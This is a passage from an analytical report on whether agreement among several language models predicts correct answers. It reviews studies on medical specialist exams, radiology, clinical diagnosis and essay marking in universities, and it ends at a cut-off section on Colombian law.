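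Unanimity improved the odds of a correct answer slightly more on GPQA than on OlympiadBench, but only 77% of unanimous GPQA answers were right, compared with 93% on OlympiadBench. Much of this gap between science and mathematics comes from the panel's much lower overall accuracy on GPQA. If that accuracy had been 82%, the figure published for DeepSeek, and unanimity had still multiplied the odds by 5.7, about 96% of the panel's unanimous answers would have been right. But the multiplier might be lower for stronger models. GSM8K has the highest accuracy in the table and a multiplier of only 1.8, and the larger GPT-4.1 has a lower multiplier than GPT-4.1 mini.

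## Does agreement predict correctness in medicine?

When nearly every model gives the same answer to a medical exam question, that answer is usually right. In the three specialist exams below, answers with strong agreement were right at least 92% of the time. But exams overstate how reliable a group of models is, because every question is meant to contain the facts needed to answer it and the right answer is always among the options. A doctor with a patient often has neither advantage, and there is much less evidence about agreement outside exams.

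### Agreement on specialist exams

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (Simsek, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from early 2025 on 203 practice questions for the European exam in gastroenterology, the specialty that treats the gut and liver. Each model answered every question five times, giving 25 answers per question. The most common of the 25 was right on 171 questions, or 84.2%. OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models, also got 171 right by a vote among its own five answers, so adding the other four models did not improve on its accuracy. Pooling the models' answers still helps a user who doesn't know which model is best, since Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 68% right by a vote among its own five answers.

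The level of agreement did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Share of the 25 answers that agree | Questions | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 118 | 92% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 70–80% | 6 | 83% |
| 60–70% | 27 | 63% |
| 50–60% | 11 | 55% |

Agreement was roughly calibrated below 90%, where the share of answers that agreed was close to the share of majority answers that were right. Questions reached the top row, at 90% or more, only if all five models favoured the same answer. One in 13 of those answers was wrong, so treating unanimity as certainty would have been overconfident.

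A reviewer who checked only the questions with less than 80% agreement would have missed half of the panel's errors. The majority answer was wrong on 32 questions, and on 16 of those at least 80% of the answers agreed.

In the same data, agreement across the mixed panel was clearly more useful than self-consistency for deciding which answers to check, the opposite of what Liu found on 30 mathematics problems. Each model gave the same answer all five times on about 95% of the questions or more, and those answers were barely more accurate than the model's answers in general (84.4% against 84.2% for o1, and 69.6% against 68.0% for Gemini). When a model's answers varied, its most common answer was wrong more than half the time. But this happened so rarely that it would have flagged only 24 of the 222 errors that the five models made between them. Agreement below 90% across the whole panel flagged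 23 of the majority's 32 errors, but also 62 questions that the majority got right.

Specialist questions don't seem to make the models' errors more independent. o1 missed 32 questions and GPT-4o missed 38. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about six of the same questions, but they missed 23 of the same ones. The error correlation averages 0.48 across all ten pairs of models, close to what Chen and Liu measured between models from different companies on general tests.

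### Three strong models and four shared failures

Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, tested newer models on 233 questions from Turkey's national exam for entry to specialist training. GPT-5.1 made five errors, Claude Opus 4.5 made eight and Gemini Pro 3 made nine. All three were right on 219 questions, exactly one was wrong on ten, exactly two were wrong on none, and all three were wrong on four.

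The majority answer was therefore right on 229 questions, one more than GPT-5.1 alone. Some models were right and others wrong on ten questions, and the majority was right on all ten. The majority was wrong on only four questions, which no model got right. Basdemirci and Tassoker don't report whether the models chose the same wrong option on those four. If they did, a doctor who checked only the questions on which the models disagreed would have found nothing to correct and missed all four errors.

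Basdemirci and Tassoker measured how closely the models' successes and failures matched, found kappas between 0.45 and 0.61, and concluded that the models' error patterns diverge. But independent errors would give a kappa of about 0, so these values suggest that the models tend to miss the same questions. Claude missed eight of the 233 questions and Gemini missed nine. By chance, they would have had about 0.3 missed questions in common, but they had four.

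Some of the four failures may be due to faults in the exam. One question is about the diagnostic criteria for coeliac disease, which have changed since 2011, when the oldest questions in the set appeared. Another is about calculating a protein's length from a number of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and the answer can depend on whether the signal that ends the protein is counted. The other two concern a blood cancer and the genes involved in pancreatic cancer. The study scored all four against the official key. An expert review would show how many are real errors that the models share.

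The exam questions were public, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, Basdemirci wrote 40 new ones. GPT-5.1 answered all of them correctly, Claude missed one and Gemini missed two. The published test statistic is possible only if Gemini also missed the question that Claude got wrong. On that question, Claude and Gemini could have outvoted GPT-5.1, the only model that was right.

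### A panel of 34 models

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical experiment on agreement, reported in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions described any scans in words, without images.

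The published tables imply that at least 80% of the models agreed on about 85 of the radiology questions, and that the shared answer was right on all but one of them. In the gastroenterology study, answers with 80% agreement were right 90% of the time. The weak models in the radiology panel may explain the difference. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on only 37% of the questions. A panel with many weak models reaches 80% agreement mainly on easy questions. Only half of the radiology questions reached that level, compared with 78% in gastroenterology. A radiologist probably needs the least help with those easy questions.

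Farajiamiri and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the share of models that give the majority answer and the share that are right. Much of this correlation follows from how the two shares are defined. They are equal whenever the majority answer is right, which was the case on roughly nine questions out of ten.

A fairer test is to compare how strongly the models agreed when the majority was right and when it was wrong. On the 104 questions with four options, median agreement was 85% when the majority was right and 58% when it was wrong. If someone drew one question of each kind at random, the one with the right majority would have the higher agreement about 86% of the time. Agreement is therefore a useful signal, though a weaker one than a correlation of 0.88 suggests.

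This comparison can't include the other 65 questions because their published figures contain an error. The median agreement for wrong majorities on these questions is given as 15%, but when 34 votes are split among five options, the most popular option must get at least seven votes, or 21%. The study's counts of right and wrong majorities are therefore approximate.

### When every model reads the same evidence

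In the second half of the experiment, all 34 models answered the questions again after reading the same report on each one. A separate model wrote each report by searching Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, and summarising what it found about the question and its answer options.

Median agreement rose from 85% to 97%, and the models' average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. Weaker models gained the most. Ministral-8B rose from 54% to 76% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 85% to 88%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%.

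The majority answer didn't improve with the report. It was right on 153 questions without it and 149 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance or errors in the tables. The extra correct votes seem to have gone mostly to answers that were already winning. The majority did better than the best single model without the report (153 against 148 for DeepSeek-R1) but worse with it (149 against 154 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Picking the best model after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, but this reversal would be expected if reading the same text removed some of the variety that makes voting useful.

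Agreement increased on the right answer for 95 questions (56%) and on a wrong answer for 11 (7%). On one question, 15 of the 34 models were right before they read the report but only six were right afterwards, when 65% of the panel gave the same wrong answer. In the worst case, the share of models with the right answer fell by more than 70 percentage points.

Even so, when the models strongly agreed, they were still usually right. With the report, at least 80% of the models agreed on about 124 questions, up from 85 without it, and the shared answer was right on about 121 of them. Errors at this level of agreement rose from one to three, too few to show a trend. On the remaining questions, the majority was right about 62% of the time, down from 82% without the report, probably because the report had settled the easier disputes. If models still disagree after they have all read good evidence,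 that may therefore be an especially strong reason to ask a specialist.

| Exam and panel | Agreement required | Questions that reach it | Agreed answers right | All majority answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology, 5 models | 90% of answers | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Genetics, 3 models | All three | 94–96% | 98–100% | 98% |
| Radiology, 34 models | 80% of models | About 50% | About 99% | About 91% |
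| Radiology, 34 models with a shared report | 80% of models | About 73% | About 98% | About 88% |

The genetics row shows a range because the four shared failures may or may not have been unanimous. When three models from 2023 agreed on the Indian premedical exam, they were right only 59% of the time. Most of the improvement since then probably comes from better models, because more accurate models are right more often when they agree, even if their agreement adds no information, as may have been the case in the genetics study.

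In the radiology experiment, no model searched for evidence on its own, as chatbots with web search do, so the results can't separate the effect of having evidence from the effect of all having the same evidence. The evidence also came from Radiopaedia, which is a good source. A report based on a withdrawn guideline could have pulled all 34 models towards the same outdated answer, so anyone relying on their agreement needs to check the report. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest giving models different retrieved evidence, which might keep the gain in accuracy and make shared mistakes rarer.

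### What the agreed mistakes were, and how much harm they could do

Three radiology questions produced strong agreement on a wrong answer, and two of them come with an explanation. One describes a patient with a lung lesion that a biopsy has shown to be cancer from the gut, but the question is about a second lesion elsewhere. Without any report, 94% of the models relied on the most striking detail and answered that the cancer had spread to the chest wall. The reference answer was encapsulated fat necrosis, a harmless lump of dead fat.

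The other question is about a patient with bone cancer who has blockages in the arteries of both lungs and whose blood pressure drops straight after major surgery. Most models chose a blood clot, the usual cause after an operation, but the reference answer was a fragment of tumour. According to Farajiamiri and colleagues, nothing in the description distinguished the two, so a clot was a reasonable guess, and a radiologist with only the text might well have made it too. Asking more models could not have helped, because the deciding fact was missing. Acting on the agreed answer would still have been dangerous for this patient, since blood thinners don't dissolve a tumour.

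Agreement between models doesn't show how much harm an error would do, so the study also had three radiologists (two board-certified and one in the last year of training) rate how severe the consequences would be if a doctor acted on each wrong option. They rated 28% as low severity, 42% as moderate and 31% as high. The study describes these as ratings of 572 incorrect outputs, but 572 is the total number of wrong options in the two question sets, so the figures include options that few or no models chose. The ratings indicate how dangerous the exam's wrong answers are in general, but they provide very little information about the errors that models share.

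The raters also agreed with one another only about as often as chance would predict (kappa 0.02). Farajiamiri and colleagues point out that harm depends on things an exam question leaves out, such as whether someone would catch the error before treatment. A hospital can't use these ratings to find out whether errors that models agree on are more or less harmful than other errors. It would need several clinicians to rate those shared errors specifically, with enough context about each patient to reach similar judgements.

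### Diagnosis without a list of options

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a doctor's work, diagnosing 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post and solve cases. Five models of GPT-4's generation listed the five most likely diagnoses for each case in order. Doctors had already given 40,762 answers to the same cases.

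Counting agreement between free-text diagnoses requires deciding when two phrases mean the same thing. The researchers matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. About 78% of the models' diagnoses matched an entry directly, and a program matched the rest to the entry closest in meaning.

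The combined list ranked diagnoses by the points they received from every participant who named them. A participant's weight was divided by the rank they gave a diagnosis, so their second choice received half as many points as their first. The weights were based on each participant's accuracy on a separate set of cases.

In a made-up case with equal weights, one model lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second, another lists heart failure first and pneumonia second, and a doctor lists only pneumonia. Pneumonia gets ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 points, and the other two diagnoses get one point each. If pneumonia is right, both models ranked a wrong diagnosis first, but neither wrong diagnosis won because the models made different errors. If both models had put the lung clot first, it would have tied with pneumonia on two points.

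Combining all five models put the right diagnosis in the top five more often than any single model did. The combination's first-ranked diagnosis was right only about as often as the best model's, much like the vote in the gastroenterology study. Combining models is therefore more useful for helping a doctor consider the right diagnosis than for choosing the final one.

These results are about choosing a diagnosis. They don't show how often a diagnosis is right when all five models rank it first, which a doctor would need to know before relying on their agreement.

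### Doctors and models make different mistakes

Models agreed with one another on the first diagnosis more often than they agreed with doctors, and the gap was especially large when both answers were wrong. The SNOMED CT medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses would almost never match by luck. The doctors read the same cases but shared fewer of the models' mistakes, which suggests that part of the overlap comes from the models themselves rather than from cases that would mislead anyone.

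Doctors and models make different mistakes, so doctors can often supply the right diagnosis when a model misses it. The right diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and a group of five doctors named it in 55% to 65%. Adding one doctor improved the results of each of the five models, and of all five models combined, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.

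Models can also catch some of the diagnoses that doctors miss, and a doctor working alone has more to gain from this than a group of five. A single doctor missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models identified it in 31% to 51% of those. A group of five doctors missed it in 22% of cases, and the models identified it in 17% to 32% of those.

A match between a doctor and a model could be stronger evidence than a match between two models, because a doctor and a model less often make the same wrong diagnosis. This isn't certain, since the average doctor also matches a model's right answers less often than a good second model would. As in a panel of models, the doctor must also commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

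Zöller and colleagues mention a procedure based on this idea, in which a second doctor joins only if the first is unsure or disagrees with the panel of models. This would save specialists a lot of time, but no second doctor would check cases in which a confident first doctor and the models agree. The procedure's safety therefore depends on how often they agree on a wrong diagnosis in the clinic using it.

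The size of the benefit in practice is uncertain. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded both the most routine problems and the hardest ones. Zöller and colleagues think the improvements they measured are probably an upper bound for clinical practice. The models are also several generations old. If models' errors become more alike as the models improve, as Goel and colleagues found on general tests, doctors' differing opinions may now be even more valuable, but doctors will be less accurate relative to the models.

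### Eleven models and an expert consensus

Some medical questions have no answer key, and doctors settle them by asking a panel of experts. Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, tested whether models would support such a panel's conclusions. They asked 11 models to answer "agree" or "disagree" to each of 31 statements that an international federation of obesity specialists had approved about combining weight-loss drugs with surgery.

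All 11 models agreed with 29 of the 31 statements. Two models rejected a statement that there is too little evidence for routine drug treatment before surgery, and one model appears to have rejected the other remaining statement. In total, about 338 of the 341 answers were "agree".

This result can't show whether agreement between the models predicts correctness, because the experts had approved every statement. A program that always printed "agree" would have matched the experts on all 31. Several statements are also hard to reject, such as one that calls for more research. The study could have tested the question by adding plausible statements that the experts had turned down, or by reversing some of the approved ones.

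The study reports a kappa of 0.81 between the models, but the published percentages give a kappa of about 0.06. Because 99% of the answers were the same, the 31 statements barely tested whether the models could tell a good statement from a bad one. The near-zero kappa reflects this rather than disagreement between the models.

Kermansaravi and colleagues do not count the 11 models as independent, because several share a design or training text. They also warn that models and experts may agree only because they draw on the same evidence. The experts published their consensus statements in 2024, so some models' training text may have included them.

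They didn't follow this caution when they combined the votes. They averaged the percentage of experts who approved a statement with the percentage of models that did. Only 74% of the experts had accepted that drugs can increase the benefit of endoscopic obesity treatment, which works through a tube passed into the stomach. All 11 models accepted it, so the average rose to 87% and the statement moved up from grade C to grade B. The models had mostly cited small pilot studies, case series and reviews, and no high-quality randomised trials had shown a clear added benefit. Eleven models that repeat the same few studies add no new evidence, but their agreement made a weakly supported recommendation look stronger. A clinician who saw only the new grade wouldn't know that the experts' doubts were unchanged.

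### What exam results can't show

Leading models now make so few errors on standard medical exams that researchers can learn little about shared errors from them. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 15 setups of current language models on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US licensing exam. The best scored 96.9%, making 40 errors. They also flagged 108 questions that may refer to a missing image. If many of the 40 errors are on those questions, a study of shared errors would partly measure which questions can't be answered.

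Patients also describe their illnesses differently from exam writers. Basdemirci and Tassoker cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 identified genetic conditions about 90% of the time from textbook-style descriptions, but only about 20% of the time when people described their own symptoms and history. Newer models would probably do better, but the drop shows how badly exam results can mislead someone about the value of agreement. In the gastroenterology study, near-unanimity multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.3. That would raise 90% accuracy to 95%, but it would raise 20% accuracy only to 36%, so the shared diagnosis would still probably be wrong. The multiplier might also change with real descriptions, and exam data can't show by how much.

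Incomplete information can even lead models to agree. In Apartsin and Aperstein's study, three models filled in times that were missing from the clinical notes. Exams rarely test for this, because their writers avoid irrelevant gaps and seldom offer "there isn't enough information" as an option. A panel of models can therefore do very well on exams and still invent the same detail when a patient's record is missing a page.

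Rare conditions are a different problem, as the question about the tumour fragment shows. Suppose that 99 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have a common illness and one has a rare illness that looks the same. If every model always names the common illness, the panel is always unanimous and is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong for every patient with the rare illness. Nobody could tell from the models' agreement which patients those are. A hospital would notice the failure only if it measured accuracy separately for the rare illness, because overall accuracy given agreement would still be excellent. An exam of 200 questions may contain one such case or none.

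The same can happen to patients whom medical research has neglected or described wrongly. Zöller and colleagues cite evidence that language models repeat false claims about biological differences between races. If several models have learned the same false claim, their agreement will be misleading for the patients the claim concerns, even if agreement is reliable on average. None of the three exam studies breaks down how accurate the models are when they agree by patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

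Guidelines also differ between countries and change over time, while an exam's answer key reflects one set of recommendations from one date. Simsek and colleagues list mismatches between European and North American guidelines as a possible cause of the models' errors, though they didn't check how many errors these mismatches explain. If most of the training text is American, a panel could agree on the American recommendation for a patient in Vienna, even where European guidelines differ. Testing the panel on an American exam wouldn't reveal this problem, because the same answer might be correct in the United States. For 39% of the gastroenterology questions, the answer key rested on expert opinion. A panel that disagrees with the key on one of those questions may be wrong, or it may agree with other experts.

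## Does agreement predict correctness in education?

Schools and universities can use language models to answer subject questions and to mark students' work. Subject questions usually have an answer key, so researchers can check agreed answers against it, as they can with medical exams. When a model marks student work, its mark can only be compared with a person's, and another person might have given a different one. Models that agree on a mark may just share the same marking tendencies, and the evidence so far suggests that they often do.

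### Questions with a right answer

*Generate-Then-Validate*, the study in which the small model Phi-2 wrote multiple-choice questions, also shows how often two models agreed on a wrong answer. Seven middle-school science teachers answered 64 of the questions, all on environmental science, and their most common answer served as the reference. Phi-2 matched it on 58 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 57. Both models gave the same wrong answer on four questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same question less than once on average.

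Phi-2 and Gemini agreed on about 59 questions and were right on about 55 of those, or 93%. Phi-2 alone was right on 91% of all questions, so agreement with Gemini added little reason to trust its answer. A teacher who checked only the questions on which the models disagreed would have found two of Phi-2's six errors.

Some of those errors may be due to flawed questions. Most of the teachers thought one question had no correct option. Phi-2 was bound to get that question wrong, because the system kept only questions for which Phi-2 was at least 90% confident in one of the options. The study also used agreement between Phi-2 and Gemini to measure whether stricter filtering produced better questions, so a mistake shared by both models would count as a sign of quality.

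Sixty-four questions in one subject are weak evidence about schoolwork in general. They are even weaker evidence about tutoring, where a pupil may ask a muddled question with no answer options. Liu's school mathematics problems don't fill this gap, because they are also clearly worded and come from a public test.

The teachers and models in *Generate-Then-Validate* also judged whether each question tested a stated learning objective, which is a matter of opinion. The teachers agreed less on this task than when they answered the questions (kappa 0.58), and the two models again agreed more than the teachers did (0.69). For half of the questions, the stated objective was the one Phi-2 had written the question to test, but a majority of the teachers judged that 11 of those 32 questions did not test it. On this task, it is much less clear who was right.

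### Teachers disagree about marks

Marking depends on this kind of judgement throughout. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite research on a UK psychology degree in which correlations between first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and were lower on optional units.

Trained raters can disagree even when they score with a detailed checklist. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used 631 written answers by German university students to tasks in economics and medicine. Between two and five trained raters had scored each answer on a list of mostly yes-or-no criteria. The study measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. On whether an answer about saving energy reached a clear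 conclusion, alpha was 0.04, barely above chance. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 37 of 103 criteria. It was better on the overall score, where alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 across the eight tasks, probably because some of the raters' differences cancelled out.

This disagreement limits what comparison with a single human mark can show. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, even a perfect marker would correlate with either of them at only about 0.77. So when a model's mark differs from a person's, either may be wrong.

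### How closely do models match human markers?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that compared models' essay scores with human ones. For 38 of them, they recorded quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps between marks more than small ones. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many fell below 0.70, the paper's benchmark for automated scoring. Correlations from another 22 studies ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

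Li and colleagues did not calculate an average because the studies differ too much. They offer four explanations for the spread in results. The studies covered different students, languages and kinds of writing. They used different models, prompts and scoring guides. They also reported different statistics, and some gave only their best result. The human marks were unreliable to varying degrees. Results varied almost as widely within some studies as between them. In one, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays.

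Agreement tended to be higher when models received a detailed scoring guide and example essays, and higher on standard public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. These are patterns across studies, since no one varied the conditions systematically. Models may also have seen some of the public essays and their scores in training. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and only seven looked at essays that test knowledge of a subject, so the synthesis is a poor guide to how a current model would mark a history essay.

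The synthesis compares models with people, but a teacher who asks three models for a mark needs to know whether the mark is more likely to be right when all three agree.

### Models agree with one another more than with teachers

Baumartz and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In one, 11 models marked short answers in mathematics and English as right or wrong, and agreed with one another more than the human raters did. In the other, four models agreed only moderately with people about university students' short answers, but much more closely with one another.

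In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) appear to have found the same thing with longer work. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, marked 67 essays in Italian from a master's course in psychology. Weighted kappa between each model's marks and the human marks ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, no better than chance. The researchers report moderate agreement among the models on the essays' coherence and originality.

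That agreement was weaker than "moderate" suggests. The study measures it with Kendall's W, which compares how several markers rank the same work and runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.29 for both criteria, but five markers who ranked the essays at random would produce an average W of 0.20. A W of 0.29 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.11 between pairs of models.

Three of the five models agreed completely on how relevant the essays were to the topic, giving every essay the full six marks. The human markers' average was 5.6, so they found at least some essays less relevant. W for relevance was only 0.07, and the study concludes that the models diverge on criteria that depend on context, but W was low because the three models' identical marks don't rank the essays.

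The human marks are also hard to rely on. Two people marked each essay, but nobody recorded who gave which mark, so the study can't show whether the two markers agreed. Most marks were near the top of the scale, which left few real differences for a model to match. Although the study is good evidence that these models couldn't reproduce these marks, it is only weak evidence that models converge on judgments that differ from people's.

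### Three models that make the same marking errors

Corsi and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, with newer models and more students. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham, on the usual UK scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and the rest for testing.

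The models' marks were close to one another, with an alpha of 0.77. All three models marked lower than the human on 43% of assignments and higher on 20%, so they erred in the same direction 63% of the time, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. Averaging the three marks gave no reliable improvement over the best single model at any of the universities. Averaging was still useful because the best model differed between universities, and the average came close to the best without anyone having to know which model that was.

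Most of the shared error came from giving middling marks to everything.

| Mark from human markers | Models' average error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 points |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (a First) | −11.9 |

When human markers scored two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. Students with first-class work would have lost the most, and all three models would have agreed on the lower mark.

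Even a perfect marker would show some of the bunching in this table, because human marks include some luck. Work that received a very high mark was, on average, lucky, and a perfect marker would give it somewhat less. But even if human markers correlated at only 0.47, the lowest figure from the psychology degree, a 10-point difference in human marks would shrink only to 4.7 points with a perfect marker. With the models it shrank to 3 points or less, so unreliable human marks can't explain all of the bunching.

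Unreliable human marks could also explain some of the errors in the same direction. If a person marks an assignment too harshly, three accurate models will all appear too generous. Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark statistically, and the models' remaining errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. This shows that the models' marks had something in common that the human mark didn't capture. It might be a shared bias, or it might be a real feature of the assignments that the person missed. Several people would have to mark each assignment independently to tell which, but each assignment had only one final mark.

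Corsi and colleagues conclude that high consensus among models did not signal correctness, noting that the models agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the agreement statistic rises when marks are more spread out, and the models' marks varied most there. Three universities are also too few to establish a relationship. A marker needs to know whether, within one university, the models are more accurate on the assignments where they agree most closely. The researchers have published all the marks, so someone could check this.

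### A short essay that three models mark down

In this made-up example, three models all give higher marks to longer essays, which are usually better. Essay A, the exception, is short but entirely correct.

| Essay | Words | Teacher's mark | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 72 | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| C | 700 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| D | 900 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
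| E | 1,100 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 67 |

The models rank the five essays in the same order and never differ by more than two points. They also rank essays B to E in the same order as the teacher. But all three put the best essay last, and their average mark for it is about 15 points too low, enough to turn a First into a lower second.

Disagreement between the models does not show when their scores are wrong. The models differ most on essay C, where their average is four points too high, and are within one point of each other on essay A. A teacher who had tested the models on a class where every good essay was long would have found nothing wrong with them.

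Human markers reward length too. In Corsi and colleagues' data, length and density of information together were the strongest predictor of both human and model marks. The clearest difference was in sentence complexity, which was associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable link with human marks. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' average mark and 11% of the variation in human marks. Averaging three models exaggerates this contrast because it removes each model's quirks, but the figure for each model alone was at least 32%.

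These are correlations, so the models may have given higher marks for some other quality that goes with complex sentences. Researchers could test this by rewriting the essays in simpler sentences, without changing their content, and having both models and teachers mark them again.

### Students whose writing loses marks

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI models in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 good answers in formal English, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and rewrote each one in three ways while trying to keep the content the same. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 graded every version out of 10, with instructions to judge only the content and ignore grammar, style and informal language. Both models still gave the rewritten essays lower marks than the originals.

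| Change to the essay | Llama's deduction | Qwen's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 points | 1.20 points |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the deductions were small and mostly within what chance would produce.

One model comes from an American company and the other from a Chinese one, and they were trained on different mixtures of languages, but both were biased against non-native phrasing. A student who wrote that way would lose about 1.1 points on average, while the gap between the two models' grades would typically change by less than half a point. Someone who compared the grades to look for problems would probably miss the bias.

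The experiment is small, and the researchers wrote all the answers themselves. Some of the rewritten essays may have had less clear arguments, which would justify part of the deduction. No teachers marked the rewritten versions, so the study can't show whether people would have been fairer.

Other work makes it more likely that the effect is real. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which models' essay scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language, which a model can sometimes infer from the text alone. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models marked grammar and other mechanical matters strictly. It suggests that human markers adjust their expectations when they know who the students are, while a model without that information may compare their writing with that of an idealised native speaker. All the models in a panel could do this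 for the same reason. The bias was larger for some aspects of writing than for others, so a single correction to the total mark wouldn't remove it.

### Can a model replace one of the human markers?

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz and colleagues tested whether a model could replace a human rater on the German answers without lowering agreement within the group. They removed one human rater at a time and put a model's ratings in that person's place. On 91 of the 103 criteria, they found a replacement that kept agreement at least as high as before.

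This is a best case because the researchers used 15 openly available models with many different prompts, and made about 200 substitutions per criterion on average. Only 14.6% of the substitutions avoided a fall in agreement, but with so many attempts, it isn't surprising that at least one worked on most criteria. A university has to choose its model and prompt before it knows which combination will work.

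A model also fits in most easily where the human raters already disagree, because replacing one of three people whose ratings barely match can hardly make agreement worse. Where the raters agreed almost perfectly on a criterion, a model had to agree with them almost perfectly too. Baumartz and colleagues point out that a model that rated more accurately than the people would lower the group's agreement. The test therefore shows only whether a model behaves like another member of the group, not whether the group is right.

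Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*. They combined the outputs of 11 scoring programs, most of them run with eight different language models, on 668 answers from the same kind of medical assessment. They used human ratings to sort the answers into two or three performance levels, then trained a simple program to predict the level from the automated scores. This program reproduced the human levels almost perfectly, although no single scoring system was good enough alone.

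This program uses the human ratings, not agreement between scores, to learn which scores to use and how much weight to give each one. It might rely on a score that disagrees with most of the others. Sorting work into two or three levels is also easier than giving it an exact mark. The researchers searched through a very large number of combinations of scores, so a university would want to see the method succeed on new answers before using it. The result suggests that models' scores can be very informative once people have marked a sample, which is a better reason for optimism than agreement between the models.

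### Relying on another school's results

Corsi and colleagues averaged the marks of three AI models and found that the result fell in the same degree class as the human markers' for 63% of assignments at Cambridge. With the same models and method, the figure was 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average error was 5.2 points at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan.

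Manchester had more very high and very low marks, which the models mark inaccurately, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error. Among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the models' average error was more than twice as large at Manchester (5.4 points against 2.4). Differences in the assignments, the students' writing or the consistency of the human markers might explain the rest. If the human marks were less consistent at Manchester, the models may not have marked much worse there. The college couldn't know which explanation applied to its own students without testing the models on their work.

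It would also need to use the same models and prompts. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini clearly worse, although the older studies in Li and colleagues' synthesis tended to report better agreement with detailed criteria. Warning the models against bunching their marks in the middle didn't help either, and it made Claude less accurate. The best prompt differed between models and seemed to differ between universities, but that comparison included only 27 usable Cambridge assignments, so some of the differences between universities are probably due to chance.

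Corsi and colleagues conclude that validation elsewhere "licenses nothing locally". This holds for accuracy, which varied greatly between universities, but the pattern of errors was more stable. All three models gave marks in too narrow a range at all three universities, so a college has good reason to expect the same and to check its strongest and weakest work first.

The college can use a sample of its own marked work to correct some of the models' errors. Claude tended to mark too low, so the researchers calculated a correction of 3.9 points from the assignments set aside for choosing prompts. Adding it to each of Claude's marks reduced the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. The models' marks were also bunched more closely together than the human marks, which was harder to correct. Stretching them to match the human spread enlarged the mistakes too, and the average error went up.

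## Does agreement predict correctness in law, hiring and research work?

On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was more accurate than most of those models but less accurate than the best one. When researchers averaged three models' judgements to find relevant medical studies, the combination did better than any of the three. In hiring, people can rarely check whether models that agree on rejecting an applicant are right, because employers seldom learn how that applicant would have done in the job.

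### A vote on Colombian law

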